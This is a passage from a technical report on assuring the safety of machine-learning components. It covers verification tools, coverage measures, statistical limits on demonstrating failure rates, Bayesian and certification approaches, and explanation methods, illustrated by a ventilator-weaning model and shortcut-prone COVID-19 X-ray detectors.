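Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no answers counted as incorrect, although its makers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that separate software can check. Without such a proof, a reviewer can at least ask for the same result from two independent verifiers.

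The MLEAP team likewise concluded that, in most cases, engineers can verify robustness only locally. Statistical testing is easier but cannot sample every input. Field trials and expert judgement are practical but provide less confidence, so the team suggested that they may suit less critical uses. It recommended combining all these methods. Numalis sells verification software and so has a commercial interest in formal methods, but the team acknowledged that few tools overcome the difficulty of scaling up.

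### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests run. This reveals little about a neural network, because a typical network runs the same code for every input. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. A neuron that stays inactive throughout testing might cause behaviour that nobody has seen.

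Experiments have cast doubt on structural coverage as a measure of test quality. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of misclassified natural inputs it contained. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated tests to increase coverage and found that they exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and favoured particular output classes.

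One reply is that counting single neurons is too crude. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, measure patterns across whole layers and report that their measure reflects how diverse a test set is. The measure could help developers choose more varied tests, but it does not make coverage good evidence of safety. Engineers cannot trace requirements to individual neurons, so a neuron may contribute to errors even if tests activate it, and one that stays inactive may be harmless.

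### When simulated results count

Simulation lets developers test situations that would be dangerous or impractical to stage, but they must show that the simulator resembles reality in the ways that affect the claim. This assumption is easy to overlook in a proof, as one VNN-COMP benchmark shows. The benchmark involves a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. To make verification manageable, the designers added a second network that generates each image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. With only four inputs left, nine tools solved all 60 problems. Their proofs cover only the images that the second network can generate, so someone still has to show that these include what a real camera would see.

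A network may respond to details that people do not notice, so it is not enough for simulated images to look realistic. Testing in the simulator that supplied the training data, as SMIRK's developers did, cannot expose a model that relies on such details. A better check is to repeat some scenarios on a test track and compare the results for each scenario. Suppose a braking system fails in 5 of 100 track runs and in 5 of the 100 matching simulated runs. If the failures occur in different scenarios, the equal rates are a coincidence, and engineers cannot rely on the simulator to identify dangerous situations.

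A simulator's agreement with real-world tests in dry daylight does not justify relying on it in snow. This is a problem because developers most need simulation for conditions they cannot easily test. They can check parts of the simulator separately, such as the radar model in heavy rain or the tyre model on ice, but they must then argue that the parts work together realistically.

The comparison can also go out of date. ISO/IEC (2025), a draft specification on verifying and validating AI that went back to its committee in October 2025, gives the example of self-driving cars. Developers have tested them mainly among human drivers, but traffic will change as more self-driving cars appear. A simulator that matched the roads when developers validated it may not match them a few years later.

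## From test results to a failure rate

To decide whether a system is safe enough, an assessor needs to know how often it will fail in use. Test results can support a claim about the failure rate if the test cases are independent and come from the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. The lowest rate they can support then depends mainly on the number of cases.

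### What a run without failures supports

Suppose a pedestrian detector fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets. It passes one randomly drawn test case with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is small, a run without failures is good evidence that the true rate is below p. Testers who accept a risk α of error can reject every failure rate of p or more once

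(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, or equivalently n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.0001 and 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and n must be at least 29,956. A good shortcut at 95% confidence is 3/p, which gives 30,000.

The 95% describes the test procedure. A detector that fails on 0.0001 or more of inputs has at most a 5% chance of passing. The probability that a detector that passes is good enough also depends on how many bad detectors developers submit, so it need not be 95%.

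If the detector fails once, the testers must add the probability of exactly one failure:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ α.

They now need about 47,400 cases to support the same claim, and about 63,000 if there are two failures. They should decide in advance how many failures to allow. If they plan 30,000 cases but extend the test to 47,400 after seeing one failure, a detector with a failure rate of exactly 0.0001 has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

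Fixing the fault does not make the earlier test results usable either. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that nobody can say in advance how serious it might be. Retraining can change a network's behaviour on any input, so the count of failure-free tests should restart from zero after retraining.

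Requiring zero failures also rejects many good systems. A detector with one-tenth of the maximum allowed failure rate would fail at least once in about 26% of 30,000-case tests. Developers who can run a larger test should plan one that allows a few failures.

### Miles and flight hours

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. They treated each mile as a test case and used American drivers in 2013 as the benchmark.

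| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a failure, to show a rate no higher than the benchmark | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate a rate equal to the benchmark to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

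A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. That is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths.

A fleet of 2,500 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six months at the same pace. But a developer is unlikely to run that many cars before approval, so most of this evidence would come too late for the first decision. Crashes and injuries are frequent enough to measure earlier, although the developer must then argue that fewer crashes will also mean fewer deaths. The benchmark also changes over time. American drivers had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and a car that matched that rate would have fallen well short of the benchmark by 2013.

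Aviation targets for failure rates are much lower. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that civil transport aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The requirement formally excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini consider it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify the other risks.

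By the 3/p rule, demonstrating this rate takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, of operation without failure. In their 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour flight. They calculate that 10,000 copies of such a system running in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

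### Why other kinds of testing do not close the gap

Testers can sometimes run a system faster than real time. In Butler and Finelli's calculations, a system that receives one input a day would take 1.3 years to test if each input took a tenth of a second. Faster testing does not help with flight control software, which already handles ten or more inputs a second. A network can process stored images quickly, but someone still has to collect new images and determine the correct answer for each.

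Another idea is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which removing faults from one program had reduced its failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less.

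Engineers could also build three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli report that when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard for every version, and networks trained on the same images could easily share weaknesses too. Measuring the rate of shared failures directly takes as much testing as the original problem.

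Littlewood and Strigini's general limit is that a system that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of surviving another t hours, if the observer knows nothing else about it. Anyone who claims much more needs strong evidence from before the test.

Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that developers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He considers quantification important for showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, a principle of British safety law. His position is compatible with Butler and Finelli's argument, which concerns failure rates below about 10⁻⁷ per hour. Developers can readily test many ML components on 30,000 cases.

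### Adding up failure rates cell by cell

A random test uses only one piece of information about each input, which is whether the model got it right. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, also examine how the model behaves on similar inputs. Their reliability assessment model divides the possible inputs into m cells and calculates

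λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

Here λ is the probability that the model misclassifies the next input, Opᵢ is the probability that this input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability of an error within that cell. An invented example with three large cells shows the effect of the weights:

| Condition | Share of inputs | Failure rate there | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
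| Rain by day | 9% | 0.1% | 0.009% |
| Rain at dusk | 1% | 2% | 0.020% |
| All conditions | 100% | | 0.038% |

Rain at dusk accounts for more than half of the failures, although it makes up only 1% of the inputs.

The cells in the actual method are so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer. Dong and colleagues demonstrate it on points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes:

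1. They measure the smallest distance between two known points of different classes, which is 0.004013 of the square's width. They then divide the square into 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004.
2. They estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by spreading a small amount of probability around every known point and adding it all up. This technique is called kernel density estimation.
3. They draw random points from each cell and count the model's errors. A labelled point in the cell supplies the correct class. If there is none, they use the class that the model itself predicts most often in that cell. If a cell contains labelled points of both classes, they assume that the model always fails there.
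4. They multiply the two estimates for each cell, add the products and combine the uncertainties into an upper confidence bound.

The result is a misclassification probability of 0.489%, with an upper bound of 0.490% at 97.5% confidence. A reviewer should question both numbers, because the model's error rate on ordinary test data was 1.8%, almost four times as high. If those data follow the operational profile, as the method assumes, that error rate is also an unbiased estimate of the misclassification probability.

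Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's robustness. It may also come from how the method treats cells without labelled points. The method counts the model's majority answer in those cells as correct, so it cannot detect when the model is consistently wrong there.

The upper bound is also suspiciously close to the estimate. It matches the published formula only if the numbers listed as variances are really standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound should be about 0.88%.

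### From points to images

Images have far too many cells to examine every one. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile from those numbers, and test a random sample of cells around existing images. The table shows their results for two networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Training | Error on test images | Estimated misclassification probability |
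|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Adversarial (on deliberately altered images) | 16.3% | 9.7% |

The two measures rank the networks in opposite orders. Each cell includes images whose colour values differ from the original by up to a tenth of the full range, and the method assumes that every image in the cell is equally likely. The adversarially trained network may be the better choice if the real camera produces such disturbances, but the ordinary network makes about half as many errors if the camera's pictures resemble the test images. The developers need evidence about the camera before choosing.

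Dong and colleagues also tried the method on three applications:

- **An underwater vehicle.** In a simulated tank, a detector had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and a docking cage. The team traced how a misclassification could bring the vehicle too close to equipment it was inspecting. They proposed human divers and remote operators as the safety benchmark, but data on human performance are scarce. Without a target, an estimated failure rate cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough.
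- **A ground robot.** This physical robot recognised five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced its average precision from 0.99 to 0.80 overall, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for the one-way sign. Dong and colleagues warn that training for robustness can make a system less reliable if accuracy falls this far.
- **A hospital tool.** For CORONET, which predicts the severity of COVID-19 in cancer patients from 11 inputs, the method agreed with an estimate from 100,000 random samples.

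Dong and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their method. Developers often balance their data between classes, so it may not follow the operational profile. New data may show that different classes lie closer together than the cell size allows. The calculation treats the estimates for different cells as independent, which is hard to justify. The image version also ignores errors in each cell's estimate. The method covers only classification, not the position or timing of a detection.

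They doubt that any other method achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions. With this many assumptions, though, the method is more convincing for finding weak regions than for estimating a failure rate for approval.

### Using what is known before the test

Assessors usually know something about a system before the final test, for example from proofs or from experience with an earlier version. They can combine this knowledge with test results using Bayesian statistics. The standard approach requires a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of failure rates. An assessor can rarely justify all of it, and the unjustified parts may determine the result.

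Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a partial belief, based on what the earlier evidence supports. The calculation then uses the prior distribution that fits this belief but is least favourable to the claim. Bishop, Bloomfield and others published an early version in 2011.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before testing, that a detector's failure rate is at most 0.00001. The claim is that the rate is below 0.0001. The least favourable prior has two parts:

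- It puts the 90% at exactly 0.00001. Of the rates the assessor believes in, this one is the least likely to produce a run without failures.
- It puts the other 10% at 0.0001. Of the rates that make the claim false, this one is the most likely to survive the test.

After n cases without failure, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where θ = 0.9, ε = 0.00001 and p = 0.0001. It reaches 95% after about 8,300 cases, compared with 30,000 in the ordinary test. The saving depends heavily on θ. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 32,700 cases, and one who starts at 95% needs none. Reviewers should therefore examine the evidence for θ as carefully as the test itself. They should also check that the developers have not used the same results twice, once to justify θ and again as part of the test.

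Dong and colleagues suggest that their cell-by-cell estimates could supply prior knowledge for Bayesian methods. But even 90% prior confidence in a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour would not make the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ testable, because demonstrating it would still take about 830 million hours, or 95,000 years, without failure.

### Certification by statistical test

The inspection company TÜV Austria and Johannes Kepler University Linz want AI certification to rest on statistical tests. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit catalogue that they and their partners have been developing since 2019. The catalogue's central idea is functional trustworthiness, which requires a precisely defined application domain, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and a valid test on independent samples from that domain.

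The domain definition covers how the inputs arise, what technical conditions they must meet and how to draw a sample. Schweighofer and colleagues use an example to show why the sampling method matters. A system detects scratches on metal parts, 80% of which are blue and 20% red. In a simple random sample, the system could score 80% by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. If the sample contains equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% requires at least 60% accuracy on red parts.

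The score must also exceed the requirement by more than chance would explain. Suppose the requirement is 90% accuracy and the system gets 94 out of 100 cases right. A system with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least that well 11.7% of the time, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level. With 188 correct out of 200, the score is still 94%, but the probability falls to 3.2% and the result is significant.

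Schweighofer and colleagues recommend stricter limits when auditors run several tests on the same data. These are needed if a developer can succeed by passing any one test. For example, if ten inadequate models each have an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Stricter limits matter less when a single model must pass every test, because a model that misses one requirement still has at most a 5% chance of passing that requirement's test.

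The catalogue has three pillars: secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. The functional requirements have 13 sections, which run from defining the use case to documenting the finished system. Auditors have found mistakes such as these:

- A team trained and tested a system only on data from German-speaking countries, although customers would use it across Europe.
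- Developers used image filters to imitate operating conditions instead of collecting images under those conditions.
- Frames from one video appeared in both the training and test data.
- The test set was too small to support the claimed performance.
- A team ignored systematic failures on unusual cases because the overall score was good.

These mistakes mostly concern how the test relates to real use, and a correct calculation would not reveal them. The domain definition is written in ordinary language, which people can interpret differently. Schweighofer and colleagues propose judging it by how an "average informed user" would understand it, by analogy with product liability law. So an assessor's judgement still determines which population the statistics describe.

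TÜV Austria has a commercial interest in audits, and its scheme is not accredited and does not replace the assessment that the EU AI Act requires. The approach suits requirements such as 99% accuracy, which can be tested with a few hundred or a few thousand cases, but it cannot overcome the limits that Butler and Finelli describe.

### When the calculated rate is wrong

A failure rate applies only to the operational profile used to calculate it. In the invented example above, suppose the maker starts selling the car in a rainier region, where rain at dusk rises from 1% to 5% of inputs and clear daylight falls to 86%. The overall failure rate triples, from 0.038% to 0.118%, although the model has not changed. Developers can recalculate the overall rate if they know the new shares, but they can detect an unexpected change only by monitoring the system in use.

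Dependent samples make a test look larger than it is. SMIRK's 208,884 verification images came from roughly two thousand simulated runs, and images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. Had every image passed, treating the images as independent would have supported a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.0015%. If all the images in a run tend to pass or fail together, the limit is closer to 0.15%. For a claim about new people, the sample is the three human figures in the verification data, and three successes cannot rule out even a 60% failure rate.

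A test can also miss failures in rare situations. A situation that makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs will occur about three times in a 30,000-case test, and a detector that always fails in it still has a 5% chance of passing. If the failure would be deadly, testers should test that situation separately. About 3,000 cases of it without failure would support a claim that the detector fails in less than 0.1% of such cases, which would add less than one failure per 10 million inputs overall. Testers can do this only if they have thought of the situation and know how often it occurs.

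An overall rate can also hide who is at risk. A self-driving car might reduce total deaths by protecting its passengers while killing more pedestrians. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a safety engineers' mailing list signed "Phil", argues that public acceptance depends on such transfers of risk and on negligent driving, as well as on net failure rates. A separate limit for each group would require enough data on that group.

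## What explanation methods can show

A failure rate does not show why a model gives its answers, and a model that is right for a bad reason may start failing when conditions change. Explanation methods are meant to show the reason. Their output may be a list of scores, a heatmap, an altered example or a diagram of causes, and the kind of output limits which claims the evidence can support.

### Scores for input features

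SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is an attribution method that comes from game theory. It treats a model's input features as players on a team and divides the prediction among them. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of features and the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction when it receives only the features in S. The second bracket is therefore the change in the prediction when feature i joins the set. The first bracket is a weight, which makes the result an average over every order in which the features could join.

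In an invented example, a model uses two features to predict whether a patient still needs a ventilator:

| Features the model receives | Predicted probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Oxygen setting only | 0.50 |
| Sedation level only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The oxygen setting adds 0.20 if it is included first and 0.50 if it is included second, so its share is the average, 0.35. Sedation adds 0.10 or 0.40, so its share is 0.25. The two shares sum to the full increase of 0.60.

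The list does not show how the features interact. In this example, half of the increase occurs only when both features are present, but a model that added 0.35 for oxygen and 0.25 for sedation would produce the same list.

With 25 features there are more than 33 million possible sets, so software usually estimates the shares. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to do this. KernelSHAP fits a regression and works with any model, while TreeSHAP is a faster method for decision trees. Engineers must also choose values to replace the missing features. They often take these from a set of background examples, and different examples can give different scores.

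### Heatmaps

The simplest attribution method for images is gradient-based saliency, which calculates how quickly the score for a class changes as each pixel changes. It can miss important features. For example, if the score rises with a feature until the feature reaches 1 and then stays flat, the gradient is zero when the feature equals 2, even though removing the feature would lower the score.

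Integrated gradients scores a feature by averaging its gradient along the path from a reference input to the real one, then multiplying by the change in the feature's value. Suppose a model's output rises by one point per unit as a feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At a value of 2, the gradient is zero even though the feature has raised the output by one point. With a reference value of 0, the average gradient is ½ and the change is 2, so integrated gradients correctly gives the feature a score of 1. DeepLIFT also addresses this problem, by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input. Both methods require someone to choose the reference.

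Grad-CAM produces a coarser map from the network's last feature maps, a stack of grids (called channels) that respond to different visual patterns:

L(u, v) = max(0, Σₖ aₖAₖ(u, v)).

Here Aₖ(u, v) is the activation of channel k at grid position (u, v), and aₖ is the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel. One of the chest X-ray networks that Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* has a grid of only 10 × 10 cells for a 320 × 320 pixel image, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels before software smooths the map.

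A heatmap shows which part of an image a network relied on, but not which feature it used there. *Mask of Truth*, which reports experiments with eye photographs, warns that a network could focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature.

### Counterfactuals, concepts and surrogate models

A counterfactual is an altered input for which the system would have given a different answer, such as the same patient with a lower oxygen setting. Finding one resembles an adversarial search, but the result should be understandable to a person and possible in reality. According to Jia and colleagues, good counterfactuals change few features, stay close to the original input and offer several different ways of reaching the new answer.

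Concept-based methods explain a network's output using ideas that people recognise instead of individual pixels. In TCAV, for example, engineers collect images that show a concept and find the direction in the network's internal values that separates them from random images. They then measure how often a small step in that direction raises the score for a class.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) applied a related method to a model that classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of the model's top concepts was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. This is a problem because wires and leads indicate that a doctor already suspected illness, not that the image shows disease.

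A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the original. To explain one prediction, LIME alters the input many times, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. Other methods imitate the whole model, for instance with a decision tree. Jia and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly accurate one could replace the model. They recommend using a simple model where it performs about as well as a complex one.

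### Causal models

A structural causal model has a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and an equation for each effect. It lets engineers distinguish observing a condition from causing it. For example, driving records might show that a detector misses more pedestrians when the headlights are on. Darkness could explain this, because it makes people harder to see and also leads drivers to switch on their headlights. If the model includes both effects of darkness, engineers can estimate what would happen if they switched the headlights on in all conditions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes such an intervention as do(X = x).

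A causal analysis can produce a chain, such as low sun → glare in the image → missed pedestrian → no braking, with an estimate of how large each effect is. Engineers can draw the arrows from their own knowledge or use software that infers them from patterns in the data. Either way, the diagram can be wrong if it leaves out a common cause of two events in it.

### Deciding when to take a patient off a ventilator

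Jia and colleagues used three explanation methods in a partial safety case for a model that advises intensive care staff. A patient on invasive ventilation breathes through a tube in the windpipe. If doctors remove the tube (extubation) too early, they may have to put it back urgently, and if they wait too long, the patient faces more discomfort and a higher risk of pneumonia. The safety requirement is that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely".

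The data came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records. The model used 25 features, such as heart rate, sedation and ventilator settings, to predict whether the patient would be ready within the next hour. Jia and colleagues compared six types of model by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who is ready above a randomly chosen patient who is not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

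| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 0.923 |
| Logistic regression | 0.827 |
| Support vector machine | 0.826 |
| Decision tree | 0.808 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.784 |
| Random forest | 0.748 |

They chose the convolutional network for its performance, although clinicians could have read a logistic regression directly.

**Influential training examples.** The team had to decide whether to train on patients whose extubation failed, meaning they needed the tube again within 48 hours. Doctors may have removed the tube too early in these cases, and a model could learn to repeat the mistake. The team trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a random test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. The network trained with the failures wrongly predicted that this patient was ready for extubation.

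The team then used influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if a training example were given slightly more weight. Three of the 15 most harmful training examples were failed extubations. Among the most influential failed extubations, more had worsened the prediction than improved it, so the team left these patients out.

This is weak evidence for leaving out failed extubations. If they made up a fifth of the training data, 15 examples picked at random would include about three of them. Results for a test patient on whom the other network was wrong might also have favored the opposite decision. The medical reason for leaving them out is more persuasive than the influence scores.

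**Feature importance.** The team averaged DeepLIFT scores over the whole data set and compared the resulting feature ranking with medical literature and clinicians' opinions. The five highest-scoring features were sedation, the share of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. These match clinical expectations, and several appear in a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero, also as expected.

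Clinicians could therefore check whether the network relied on sensible factors without understanding its internal calculations. Jia and colleagues prefer rankings to extracted rules for this purpose, because clinicians can agree on which factors matter even when they cannot agree on a rule.

A reviewer should still ask about the averaging, because a feature with little effect overall can matter a lot for a few patients. The reference input also needs justification, because it combined the lowest value of every feature in the data and is unlikely to describe any real patient.

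The network gave a 78-year-old woman a score of 0.93, and any score above 0.5 means ventilation should continue. Jia and colleagues generated three counterfactuals, which are altered versions of her record, that lowered the score to 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36. Each changed at least five features, which they take as a sign of robustness for this patient.

But the three examples do not prove that five changes are the minimum. All of them halved one airway pressure, changed the ventilator mode and recorded a successful breathing trial. One made only two further changes, both small: blood oxygen fell from 98 to 96, and the volume of each breath rose from 541 to 560. The team could check whether the three shared changes are enough on their own.

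Jia and colleagues then placed the results in a GSN diagram, under the top claim that the model meets the safety requirement:

| Claim | Evidence | State of this part of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable | None in this study | Not developed |
| The choice of algorithm weighs performance against explainability | AUC comparison | Supported |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence scores | Needs more evidence, for example on training settings |
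| The software is technically correct | None in this study | Not developed |
| The model performs well | AUC comparison | Supported |
| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Needs many more patients |
| Predictions rest on clinically valid factors | Feature ranking, literature and expert opinion | Supported |

The performance claim is weaker than its place in the diagram suggests. The network outperformed five other models, but this does not show that it is accurate enough to use or that 0.5 is a safe threshold for recommending tube removal.

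Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable for safety assurance but not sufficient. The methods describe what a model does, but clinicians still have to judge whether that behavior is appropriate. The model they studied had not been used on patients, and they state that their evidence does not justify such use. Clinical trials would often be necessary as well.

### A shortcut in COVID-19 detectors

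Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar detectors to find out what such networks learn. They suspected the training data because many groups had taken X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so a network could score well just by recognising the source.

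To reproduce this situation, DeGrave and colleagues combined 408 positive images, collected from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. They trained other networks on data from one region of Spain, where they expected less of a problem. Both groups of networks had an AUC of 0.99 on new images from the same sources as their training data. On images from the other data set, the AUC fell to between 0.70 and 0.76, so the networks lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing.

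The fall showed that something was wrong, and the explanations helped identify it. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows on the image, or the image's edges. The team also trained a second kind of network to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and vice versa. This network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also added or removed text markers.

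DeGrave and colleagues then tested these clues by experiment. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted probability of COVID-19 in the negative image rose from about one in a million to 50%, and only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised it more. The probability in the positive image fell only from above 99.99% to just under 99%, so the network was also using other evidence. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of another negative image also raised the predicted probability, from about 0.001% to 0.8%.

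Testing at another hospital would not have exposed every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both data sets. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both hospitals, a detector can rely on it and still perform well in the outside test. They therefore consider explanation necessary before clinical use. They also recommend better data, and in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* they suggest that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images.

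Developers need to examine many images to find such shortcuts. A system can appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, Janizek warns in an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). Heatmaps can't highlight some shortcuts because they have no specific location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast could reveal the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public data set assembled by computer scientists. Three data sets curated by medical professionals did not have this problem. People may also be unable to see the cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays or brain scans even when people can't see any sign of it.

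Finding a general weakness is also different from spotting an individual mistake. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps could reveal individual mistakes by measuring how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest. They used two networks, data from three sites in the United States and Vietnam, and 303,768 decisions per network. Heatmaps for wrong diagnoses were usually as plausible as those for correct ones, because strong but misleading evidence also tends to lie in the chest.

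Adding the heatmap measure to the model's confidence improved the AUC for detecting errors by at most 0.011. For one network, adding the measure made error detection worse at the Vietnamese hospitals, where the link between heatmaps and errors was the reverse of that at the training hospital. A sensible heatmap is therefore poor evidence that a particular diagnosis is correct.

### When a list cannot replace a chain of causes

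Some safety claims need a kind of output that popular explanation methods cannot produce. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for self-driving cars, using 19 criteria drawn from AMLAS and the international road vehicle safety documents ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. One criterion for identifying hazards requires the output to contain a directed path from an input condition to dangerous behaviour.

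SHAP fails this criterion however well engineers apply it, because a ranked list of features doesn't show the causal relations between them. For example, the list might place brightness first and braking distance second without indicating whether one affects the other.

Priyadershi and colleagues scored six classes of method on whether their type of output could satisfy each criterion:

| Method | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
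|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactuals | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasons from the driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

Priyadershi and colleagues also compared the best causal method with the best non-causal one at each stage of development and use. A method received two points for each criterion it satisfied and one for each it partly satisfied. In hazard identification, the structural causal model scored 8 out of 8 and counterfactuals scored 3, a gap of 62.5% of the available points. The gap was 50% for both data management and incident investigation. They conclude that these three stages require causal methods. At the other four stages, the best non-causal method scored at least as high as the best causal one.

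This result depends on how Priyadershi and colleagues read the standards. Where a standard calls for causal evidence, they take it to mean evidence about interventions in Pearl's sense. An engineer could instead take it to mean a well-reasoned account of how a failure arises, which a team might assemble from tests and expert analysis. The researchers acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. They also say that five of the 19 criteria are their own formal versions of what the standards imply, and all five belong to the three stages where causal methods scored highest. They did the scoring themselves and plan to have outside experts repeat it.

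The argument about SHAP's output holds whichever definition is used, because the output is a list that does not show causal links between its items. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, are more optimistic about using SHAP to uncover mechanisms in science and engineering, but they propose combining it with causal inference, which would supply those links.

### The pilot on driving clips

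A method can have the right type of output and still give the wrong answer. Priyadershi and colleagues piloted three of the six methods on one driving model, using 1,996 real driving clips. The data covered seven disturbances, including fog, rain and changes in brightness, at several strengths.

The causal model's diagram had arrows linking only three of the seven disturbances to changes in the car's planned path: brightness, darkness and image noise. A less strict statistical threshold added fog. Motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor were never linked to the path, although they did affect it. Priyadershi and colleagues attribute these missing links to the statistical test that the software used to find arrows. In a separate test, a learned diagnosis method identified the root cause from its later effects correctly 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% expected from always choosing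 the most common answer.

SHAP placed the active disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of the failures in which the driving model's written reasons had not changed. In one of these failures, extra brightness moved the planned path by 32 metres, but SHAP ranked brightness eighth and the causal model identified a symptom instead of the cause.

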